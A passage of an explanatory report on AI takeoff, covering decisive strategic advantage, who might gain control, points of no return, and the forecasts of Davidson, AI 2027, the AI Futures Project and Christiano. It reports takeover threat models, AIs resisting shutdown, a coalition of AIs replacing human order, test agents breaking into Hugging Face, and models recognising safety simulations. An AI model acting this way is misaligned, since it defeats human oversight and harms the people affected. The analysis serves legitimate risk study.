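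A state with a decisive advantage may decline to use it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the things that hold people back would not apply to an AI. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, for example, but an AI might have goals that made such a bet worthwhile. An AI could have such goals, but high intelligence doesn't imply them, and it could equally have goals that made it cautious.

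If an AI did take control, it might keep it more easily than human rulers have. Dictators die and their successors quarrel, but Genewein and colleagues note that an AI can move to new hardware and restore itself from an exact copy, memories included. Copies might still become different from one another as they had different experiences, and then nothing would guarantee that they kept working together.

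### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage is easiest to imagine after a takeoff of a few days, which would leave rivals no time to respond. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could also gain such an advantage during a soft takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

Kokotajlo started from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and their replacements soon were too. He concluded that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If technology advanced 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and if it advanced 100 times as fast, about 4 months should be. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, and he thought a project that kept its discoveries secret might hold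 on to one.

One reader objected that a country's strength depends on its surroundings. The Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have lost the trade that supplied its army. An AI company likewise depends on outside suppliers for chips and power, so a lead in software might not be enough if those suppliers stopped selling to it.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has as many secret ideas as its rivals would discover in one year at the old pace. If everyone then works 100 times as fast, the rivals catch up in less than four days. Kokotajlo reasoned that a decisive lead at that pace is 0.3 years, or about 110 days, so the company would need about 30 times as many secret ideas as it started with.

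He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project kept all its discoveries secret, a company that began a year ahead would stay a year ahead, more than three times the lead it needed. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance but loses most of its lead in time.

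Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a decisive advantage is harder to get the more widely projects share progress. He still thought one was possible. He guessed that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to get one.

The outcome therefore depends on how much companies hide from one another. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are the kind of secrecy Kokotajlo had in mind. But other companies may make the same discoveries independently, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Spying and leaks might also spread secrets, though Kokotajlo doubted that they would speed up as much as research would.

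Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had thought. Christiano accepted that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller organisation could. Kokotajlo had been imagining a company that gained power over its own government, for example by lobbying, and usually a company that had already been taken over by its own AIs.

### Who would be in control?

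"Loss of control" can describe several quite different outcomes. In Bostrom's best-known case, a single AI gains a decisive advantage and uses it. This usually requires an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended, since knowingly handing over that much power would be in nobody's interest.

A small group of people could instead end up in control by using AI that did exactly what they told it to. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. If obedient AIs could do those people's jobs, a president or the head of an AI company might need hardly anyone's cooperation to seize power. Safety research aimed at making AI follow instructions would not prevent this, and might make it easier.

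Many AIs could also take control together, with none far ahead of the others. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people who have mostly behaved themselves join in once they see a chance of success. Kokotajlo has described a similar scenario in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and replace the human order with one they prefer.

Finally, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone in particular gaining it. Governments and companies respond to people's wishes partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, employees and customers. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each decision to use AI might be sensible for whoever makes it, and those who held back would lose out to competitors.

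Retired people are a possible counterexample. Most no longer work, yet many governments treat them generously, largely because they vote. Everyone else might be able to live on similar terms. But pensioners' votes count because working people run the institutions that put those votes into effect, and nobody knows whether those institutions would last if AI ran nearly everything. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly add that delegating decisions permanently disempowers people only if they lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back.

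| Who ends up in control | Must one party be far ahead of the rest? | Must AI have goals that people didn't intend? | Does it fit the takeoff definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A small group using AI | Yes | No | Yes, if their AI could itself take control |
| Many AIs together | No | Yes | Only if "an" AGI can mean many systems |
| No one in particular | No | No | Doubtful |

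Gradual disempowerment fits the Alignment Forum's definition of takeoff badly, because there may never be a system that could control civilisation. People could therefore lose their say in the future, which is the outcome they fear, while takeoff was still unfinished under that definition.

### The point of no return

The date on which AI visibly takes over may be too late to be useful to someone deciding what to do about AI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo proposed using the point of no return instead, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He thought this might come years before anyone deployed a superhuman AGI.

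He raised the idea in conversations about careers. If it takes ten years to become an influential safety researcher and the point of no return is five years away, the training will finish too late to help, even if AI doesn't visibly take over for another fifteen. Toby Ord made a similar point about other catastrophes. With climate change, for instance, the worst effects may come long after the last chance to prevent them, so it makes sense to focus on the time when people can still act.

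Kokotajlo has also written that the point of no return is what matters in debates about takeoff speed. Someone who uses takeoff to mean the time left to notice a problem and respond has good reason to end it there, since nothing people do later will make much difference. But this takeoff may be shorter or longer than one that ends when AI becomes able to control civilisation. Suppose human-level AI arrives in year 0 and some AI gains that ability in year 5. If people depend so heavily on AI by year 3 that they can't change course, takeoff lasts three years instead of five. If the AI instead cooperates with people until year 7, and they can still change course until then, takeoff lasts seven years.

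A point of no return also depends on what people can do. One critic compared it to catching a falling ball in a net, where the moment it becomes too late depends on the strength of the net as well as on the ball. A government that can shut down data centres has a later point of no return than a researcher who can only publish papers. Better safeguards could also postpone that point. Kokotajlo himself noted that influence over the future might fade over several years instead of ending on one day.

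*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, when people could still switch powerful AI off but governments no longer have the will to do it. A commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so losing it can't be a point of no return. The objection holds unless AI becomes impossible to switch off before the will comes back. If governments lose interest for three years and AI becomes impossible to switch off after two, they pass the point of no return as soon as they lose interest, though nobody could be sure of that at the time.

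### "No longer in control"

In November 2026, after METR published its report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Several people asked what that meant.

A pseudonymous writer on AI known as janus raised the possibility that people had already lost control three months earlier, and asked whether Lifland had something concrete in mind, such as AI preventing people from shutting it down. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, found the phrase confusing because some people used it as a euphemism for human extinction and others used it for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

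These meanings would require different evidence. If loss of control means that AI would prevent a shutdown, people could test for it by trying to switch the AI off, although a failed attempt would be very dangerous. Extinction would be unmistakable, but it could come years after people lost control. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious test, and someone could argue that it began when companies started to rely on AI for important decisions. Under this last meaning, Janus's question about the previous three months is hard to answer, even though it sounds like a joke.

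Lifland's warning makes most sense if he meant the point of no return, though his wording doesn't make this explicit. Extinction within three months would be a far stronger claim than his forecast of when AI could take over AI research.

### Is intelligence power?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's possible future with the present situation of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People became dominant because of their mental abilities, not their strength, so a more intelligent machine might come to dominate people.

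The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that intelligence can matter more than strength, but it is weak evidence of how fast a more intelligent newcomer could take over. A lone human in the forest is no match for a gorilla. People gained power over other animals by accumulating tools and knowledge over many thousands of years. An AI would start with human knowledge and could work much faster, but it would face billions of people who already own nearly everything and, unlike gorillas, can understand the threat.

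Critics often say that the argument moves from intelligence to power without justifying the step. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's treatment of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument. If "intelligence" means skill at the kinds of problem that AI companies test, a very intelligent system could still fail to achieve its goals. If it means the ability to achieve goals of every kind, including political and military ones, a superintelligent system is powerful by definition, but proving the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that an AI is superintelligent.

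Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, makes the practical version of the objection in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. He says nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have developed over decades.

Karnofsky answers that people would put AIs in important jobs themselves, so the AIs wouldn't have to break in. Companies and armies have strong reasons to do this, and over time AI might operate vehicles, factories and weapons. This seems a better answer than any appeal to extraordinary intelligence. It also means the outcome depends on decisions people haven't made yet. If a government kept AI out of its weapons and limited what AI could do without human approval, it would be harder for AI to gain control, however intelligent it was.

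### Slow institutions

The best-known argument that AI won't transform the world suddenly is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In Genewein and colleagues' summary, AI's effects could be profound, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful applications. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to test it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is responsible for mistakes. They expect adoption to remain slow in work where mistakes could do serious harm. People and organisations would then have years to notice problems and would keep control of most important decisions.

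Critics reply that the most careful users don't determine how quickly everyone else adopts AI. In July 2025, after an update by xAI, its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse. The company briefly took it down, and when it returned, people went on asking it factual questions. One careless company doesn't show that hospitals or armies will be careless too, but AI can be dangerous even if it spreads unevenly. If one country's army adopted it quickly, cautious adoption elsewhere could make the imbalance worse.

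Adoption may also matter less at the start of a takeoff, because an AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for other industries. That could produce superintelligence in a world that had hardly changed. But to control that world, the system would have to act outside the company, where it would face the same suppliers, laws and physical delays as anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against fast control than against fast progress in AI. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because slow adoption gives people time to respond but is also how the disempowerment would happen.

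### Services and rivals

Control also needs someone or something to exercise it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI might reach superhuman ability without producing an agent that could take over. He pictured a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or improving another service. People could combine them to do anything a superintelligence could do, but no service would have long-term plans for the world.

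Today's general-purpose models don't look much like Drexler's picture, but a model can have general ability without having general goals. A company can give the same model a thousand separate jobs, each with its own limits, and end each process when its job is finished. The greater difficulty for Drexler's picture is that customers also want AI that can run a long project with little supervision. If companies supply it, there will be agents as well as services.

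Many powerful agents might keep one another in check. In a 2007 talk that a commenter on *Superintelligence 7* transcribed, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a large society of AIs and people under a common constitution. He said that people might think too slowly to supervise AI, but that AIs could supervise other AIs, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules.

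Cold Takes replies that a balance of power between AIs doesn't protect people if the AIs share goals that people don't have and are willing to cooperate. The outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans. The reply is sound if the AIs would cooperate, which it assumes. Karnofsky makes this assumption deliberately, because he wants to know what would happen if AIs did turn against humanity, and he leaves whether they would for later.

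Copies of the same model might cooperate easily and share the same faults, which would make them poor checks on one another. Systems from rival companies, with different training, might be more likely to expose one another. In the mathematics case study, some AI agents boycotted a cheating trick, which suggests that supervision by AI can work to some extent, but this falls far short of showing that it would work when control of the world was at stake.

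### What the control framing gains and costs

Defining the endpoint of takeoff as control over civilisation's future ties the definition to what people care about. If AI outperformed every research institute but people could still decide what to do with it, many of the worst fears about takeoff would not have come true. A definition based only on intelligence would not distinguish that world from one in which nobody could stop the AI. With control as the endpoint, people who forecast takeoff must also consider access, rivals and safeguards.

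A drawback of this definition is that it includes a disputed causal claim. Someone who predicts a two-year takeoff is predicting that within two years AI will be able both to outthink civilisation and to control it. A reader who wanted only a forecast of AI progress may not notice the prediction about control. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every prediction about test scores and research and still say that takeoff will never finish, because they think human institutions will keep control.

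The endpoint is also hard to observe. Researchers could test whether an AI met something like DeepMind's standard by giving it problems that had defeated large organisations. But they have no safe way to test whether it could control civilisation, and if it could but didn't, there might be no event to mark when takeoff ended.

Forecasters could avoid most of this by estimating separately how long AI would take to get from human level to a stated standard of superintelligence, and when, if ever, it could take control, given the access and rivals they expect it to have. Karnofsky might say AI could take control before it reaches superintelligence, since he thinks enough human-level AIs could do so, while Narayanan and Kapoor might say it never could.

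## How forecasters use the concept

Forecasters usually start with two takeoff milestones, such as the automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. They estimate how long the research between the milestones would take at a known pace, then divide by how many times faster they expect AI to make it. If the next milestone is three years of research away at today's pace and AI makes research five times as fast, reaching it takes about seven months.

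An error in either estimate changes the answer by the same factor. If the speed-up is 2.5 instead of five, the step takes fourteen months instead of seven. Both estimates also have to use the same baseline. METR's figures imply that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, so three years at that pace is about five years of unaided research. If "fivefold" means five times the unaided pace, the same step takes about a year.

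### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the distance between the two thresholds in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Training an AI with twice the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient takes six times the effective compute.

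Suppose the second AI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts three years. If AI helps with the research and raises growth to thirtyfold a year, takeoff lasts about two years.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and would become significantly superhuman within a year after that. Most other writers start measuring takeoff at about the 100% point, where Davidson stops. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his post, defines AGI as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, whether it is one system or many. Anyone who measures takeoff from AGI should therefore compare their forecast with the final year of Davidson's, not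 the three years before it.

The model is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the coding agents that changed how AI companies work. But the first draft of *AI 2027*, later abandoned, used a simplified version of it for the takeoff.

### The takeoff forecast of AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, describes takeoff as a sequence of four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, and the second is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can take over AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is vastly better at AI research than the best human. The last is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

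For each milestone, the forecasters estimated how much AI would speed up research by then. They also estimated how long human researchers would take to reach the next milestone if they worked without AI and improved only software.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Human-only time to next milestone | Forecast date (range) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
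| SIAR | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 times | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 over the 19 years' worth of work between SAR and SIAR. If it rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of work, the step takes about three and a half months, rather than the roughly nine months it would take at a constant speed-up of 25. That is close to the four months between the forecast dates. By the same method, the 95 years of work between SIAR and ASI take about two months.

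However, the forecast dates for SIAR and ASI are five months apart, probably because the estimates of remaining work have very long upper tails. The 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years of human research for the first step and 2.4 to a million years for the second. With the same rising speed-ups, the first step could take from 13 days to six years, and the second from a day and a half to nearly 1,700 years.

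AI 2027 summarises the forecast as about one year from superhuman coders to superintelligence. That is a reasonable middle estimate given the inputs, but the inputs are consistent with almost any length of takeoff. The team used the model mostly as a sanity check on a story they had largely written without it, so the scenario's precise months shouldn't count as additional evidence for the model.

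The AI 2027 scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. Other members gave medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

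### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these separate steps with a model of the whole feedback loop. The model has three stages: AI automates coding, then it automates research taste (the judgement needed to choose good experiments), and then an intelligence explosion may follow.

In the model, computing power and coding labour are inputs to experiments. Automated coding lets a company run more experiments, but without more chips the gain is limited. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. If a company runs twice as many experiments and learns three times as much from each, its research effort rises sixfold. That effort improves the software, though each improvement is harder to find than the last, as in the growth equation. Better software and more training compute then produce a more capable AI, which does more of the coding and chooses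 better experiments.

Reports on the model gave 2031 for an automated coder and 2034 for superintelligence. That is three years from full coding automation to superintelligence, compared with about one in AI 2027's forecast, so both the start and the expected length of takeoff had changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains that the new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

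Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, but by April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including newer models and METR's revised measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

He had also thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, getting from one year to three takes a little over six months. So roughly six months of the change in his forecast came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires, not from a new measurement of how fast AI is improving.

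Because this bar is hard to set, the forecasters looked for other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, acknowledges that no finite task length may correspond to an automated coder. The forecasters preferred a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the remainder. If uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, for example, the remainder would have doubled from 0.5 to 1. Five more doublings at the same rate would raise uplift to 33 two and a half years later.

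Using uplift brings the forecast closer to what matters for takeoff, because uplift measures how much AI helps with real work. But forecasters still have to decide how much uplift counts as an automated coder, and the estimate of current uplift comes largely from engineers' self-reports. The August update changed the forecast dates only slightly.

### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic changed forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

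All the authors now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their milestone for AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They reached the SAR forecast after comparing several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
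| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

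The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic. A mistake in METR's estimate or in Anthropic's own ratings would affect several rows at once. Most of the simple extrapolations also ignore the further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

For the last row, the forecasters ran their model with many assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. This is an inference from the speed-up, and it fits poorly with METR's finding that AI was still mainly assisting people. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

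A more serious problem with filtering is that if fewer than 4% of runs matched the evidence, the model may have the wrong structure, and then the surviving runs are a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the post might contain mistakes, though they considered these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

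At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's overall pace was 1.3 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution was a speed-up of about 1.2 times. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so his forecast would be right and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

thezvi thinks the update goes in the right direction but somewhat too far. In a later post, thezvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 a little under 50%, while saying it would be surprising if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

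The November update was mainly about when takeoff starts. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, but an earlier start doesn't by itself mean a shorter or longer takeoff. If a forecaster expected SAR in 2030 and superintelligence in 2032, and now expects them in 2027 and 2029, takeoff still lasts two years. If the forecaster now expected superintelligence in 2028 instead, takeoff would last only one year.

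The TED-AI forecast is relevant to takeoff duration, although TED-AI is not superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If TED-AI can't come first, it has a 71% chance of arriving before 2028 given that SAR does. When both arrive by then, the step between them takes at most a year, and usually much less.

Stronger feedback than expected is also some reason to predict a shorter takeoff from SAR onwards, though it could lengthen takeoff measured from AI's first substantial effect on research. Within about a year and a half, this group's forecast for the start of takeoff moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and most of the way back, a larger shift than the one-year length of takeoff in AI 2027.

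### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano, who had long defended a gradual takeoff, also gave very short timelines in November 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

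This forecast is about when takeoff ends. But if AI can't yet take over AI research, the forecast also limits how long takeoff can last, because the whole transition from SAR to superintelligence would have to happen within the year. Christiano therefore gives at least a one-in-three chance that takeoff would take less than twelve months if there is no slowdown. If world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast under his 2018 test, because output would not have doubled over a four-year period first.

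BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the board member thought AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but said AI companies are putting far more money and attention into it than into mathematics. The comparison makes a sudden jump in AI research more plausible but doesn't show that one will happen.

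Christiano gave separate forecasts for AI takeover, which he defined as AI systems pursuing goals and running things as people do today, with nobody able to stop them. When Patel asked how likely this was within the next year, he answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved as fast as they could, without precautions that slowed them down.

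Constantin (2026) turned this comparison into a single figure in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The headline is a fair reading, but Christiano was describing the rough size of the risk, and 5% or 15% would also fit his words. Dividing his 10% by his one in three doesn't give the chance that superintelligence would take over, because he allowed for a possible slowdown in the first estimate and assumed none in the second.

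In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three public lectures, Christiano (2026) saw a high risk of takeover within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He said any such figure is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on. His forecasts therefore differ in kind from the AI Futures Project's, which at least show how changing an assumption changes the date.

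Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the shortest forecasts are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. It also describes a small circle in which, for example, Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra. Many of the November forecasts also respond to the same METR report, so their similar dates are weaker confirmation than they would be if the forecasters had worked from separate evidence.

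*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published later that month, shows that informed people still disagree widely. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so a reader who saw only his median would not know that he takes a much earlier explosion seriously.

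### Interviews, surveys and panels

These forecasters all spend much of their time thinking about takeoff, so they may not represent AI researchers in general. For their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

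The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth that eventually sustains itself without people. All but two participants were comfortable discussing this as a natural consequence of automating AI research. They disagreed widely about when and how quickly it would happen. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

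Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is a poor estimate of opinion across the field. Only 14% of those invited took part, and the team found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages.

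AI Impacts has asked much larger groups about what follows human-level AI. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the probability that AI vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%.

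So the typical respondent expected this last step to take longer than two years, even though it starts well beyond SAR. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a much faster transition. But most respondents had probably thought less about the question than professional forecasters have, and they answered before ChatGPT came out.

Another question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people described the argument that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years of AI doing nearly all research and development. Slightly more than half of those asked gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The two surveys' results are compatible, because technology could advance very fast for several years before AI became vastly better than people at every profession.

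METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study of about twenty AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the chance that, by 2029, three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in one year. The median expert put it at about 20% and the median superforecaster at about 8%. With so few participants, replacing a handful of them could have changed either figure considerably.

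METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which makes those probabilities look low. But the estimate covers only one company, and a pace of three was at the top of its range.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel, which had about 340 experts when it began publishing results in 2025. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which makes it a late milestone, like TED-AI.

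These dates are for the arrival of AGI and don't measure how long takeoff would last. They are evidence against the AI Futures Project's start date, but not against its view of how quickly AI would advance once it could do its own research.

### Checking a forecast of takeoff

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters can't check their predictions of how long one will last against past cases. They can check what their models predict for the years before it starts. AI 2027 helps with this because it gives figures at particular dates for company revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research.

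The results so far depend heavily on the date and the measure. According to Second Thoughts, an earlier grading by the forecasters found that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point, while AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The November update then put the research speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

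Part of that reversal may be real acceleration, but METR also had access to unreleased models and company data that the forecasters had lacked. Meanwhile, the scenario was well ahead of Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI. A forecast can therefore be ahead on one measure and behind on another in the same month. The speed-up of research deserves the most weight for takeoff because it determines whether years of work can be done in months, but it is also among the hardest measures to estimate from outside.

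Milestones could become harder to track. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders might not learn that AI had reached one milestone until it had already reached the next.

Even a clear outcome would not show whose model of takeoff was right, because Kokotajlo and Erdil both allow for either result. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 55% and Erdil puts it at 20%. If none happens, Erdil will have given the actual outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 45%, which favours Erdil by less than two to one. If one happens, the result favours Kokotajlo by almost three to one.

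The shortest forecasts also assume that nobody slows down. If Christiano thought there was a 40% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, his forecast of a one in three chance would fall to one in five. If developers did slow down, the failure to reach superintelligence within the year would no longer count against his original forecast. To judge it, people would have to check whether research had sped up as much before the slowdown as a one-year path to superintelligence required by that date.

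## How alignment and governance writers use the concept

Many plans for making advanced AI safe depend, sometimes implicitly, on how takeoff goes. Fixing problems as they appear works only if they appear in AI too weak to cause a catastrophe, and if there is time to fix them before the next model arrives. Regulating AI after the first serious accident works only if people survive it and then have enough time to pass a law.

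Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022) that the speed of takeoff affects what safety researchers should work on. In a gradual takeoff, AI would be a huge industry before it became able to take over, so many more people would be working on its safety by then, some of them for commercial reasons. He therefore thought researchers who start early should choose problems that those who join later will neglect or won't have time for. In a sudden takeoff, the few people who already worry about AI might have to do most of the safety work.

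### Learning from weaker systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training while it strengthened security and monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI also announced a rewrite of its safety framework and acknowledged that its earlier safety assumptions had been too weak. The harm was real but limited enough that people could respond, which is roughly how learning from weaker systems should work.

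OpenAI made the announcement about five weeks after the break-in. If AI had been producing a better model every two weeks, two more generations would have arrived by then. The size of each step matters too. Ord warns that self-improvement could make each new release such a big advance that society never gets to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that AI's general abilities will rise without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase. DeepMind's plan relies on this because it involves testing safety methods on each new model to find out which assumptions fail as AI improves. Progress could still be fast under this assumption, and DeepMind takes seriously the possibility that research will accelerate.

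Suppose ten models, each slightly better than the last, lead from human level to superintelligence. Researchers have six months with each model if this takes five years, but only about two weeks if it takes five months. A safety test that takes a month is useful only in the slower case, even though progress is equally smooth in both. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* raises the same worry about Anthropic, where each faster round of development would leave less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

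In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that practice on weak AI can't remove the main difficulty. Safety methods tested only on AI too weak to kill everyone will have to work the first time developers run an AI that could do so if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, because engineers can test the parts on the ground but can't bring the probe back for repairs.

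That argument doesn't depend on a short takeoff. Even if every model is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will be the first that could succeed at a takeover. Gradual progress helps a lot if this model behaves much like its predecessor, but less if the predecessor behaved well only because misbehaving would have failed. So DeepMind's plan and the book disagree largely about how much researchers can learn about the first dangerous model by testing the last harmless one. Researchers can try to find out how a model would behave by putting it in a simulated situation where a takeover would succeed, though a sufficiently capable model might recognise the simulation.

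### Having AI do the alignment research

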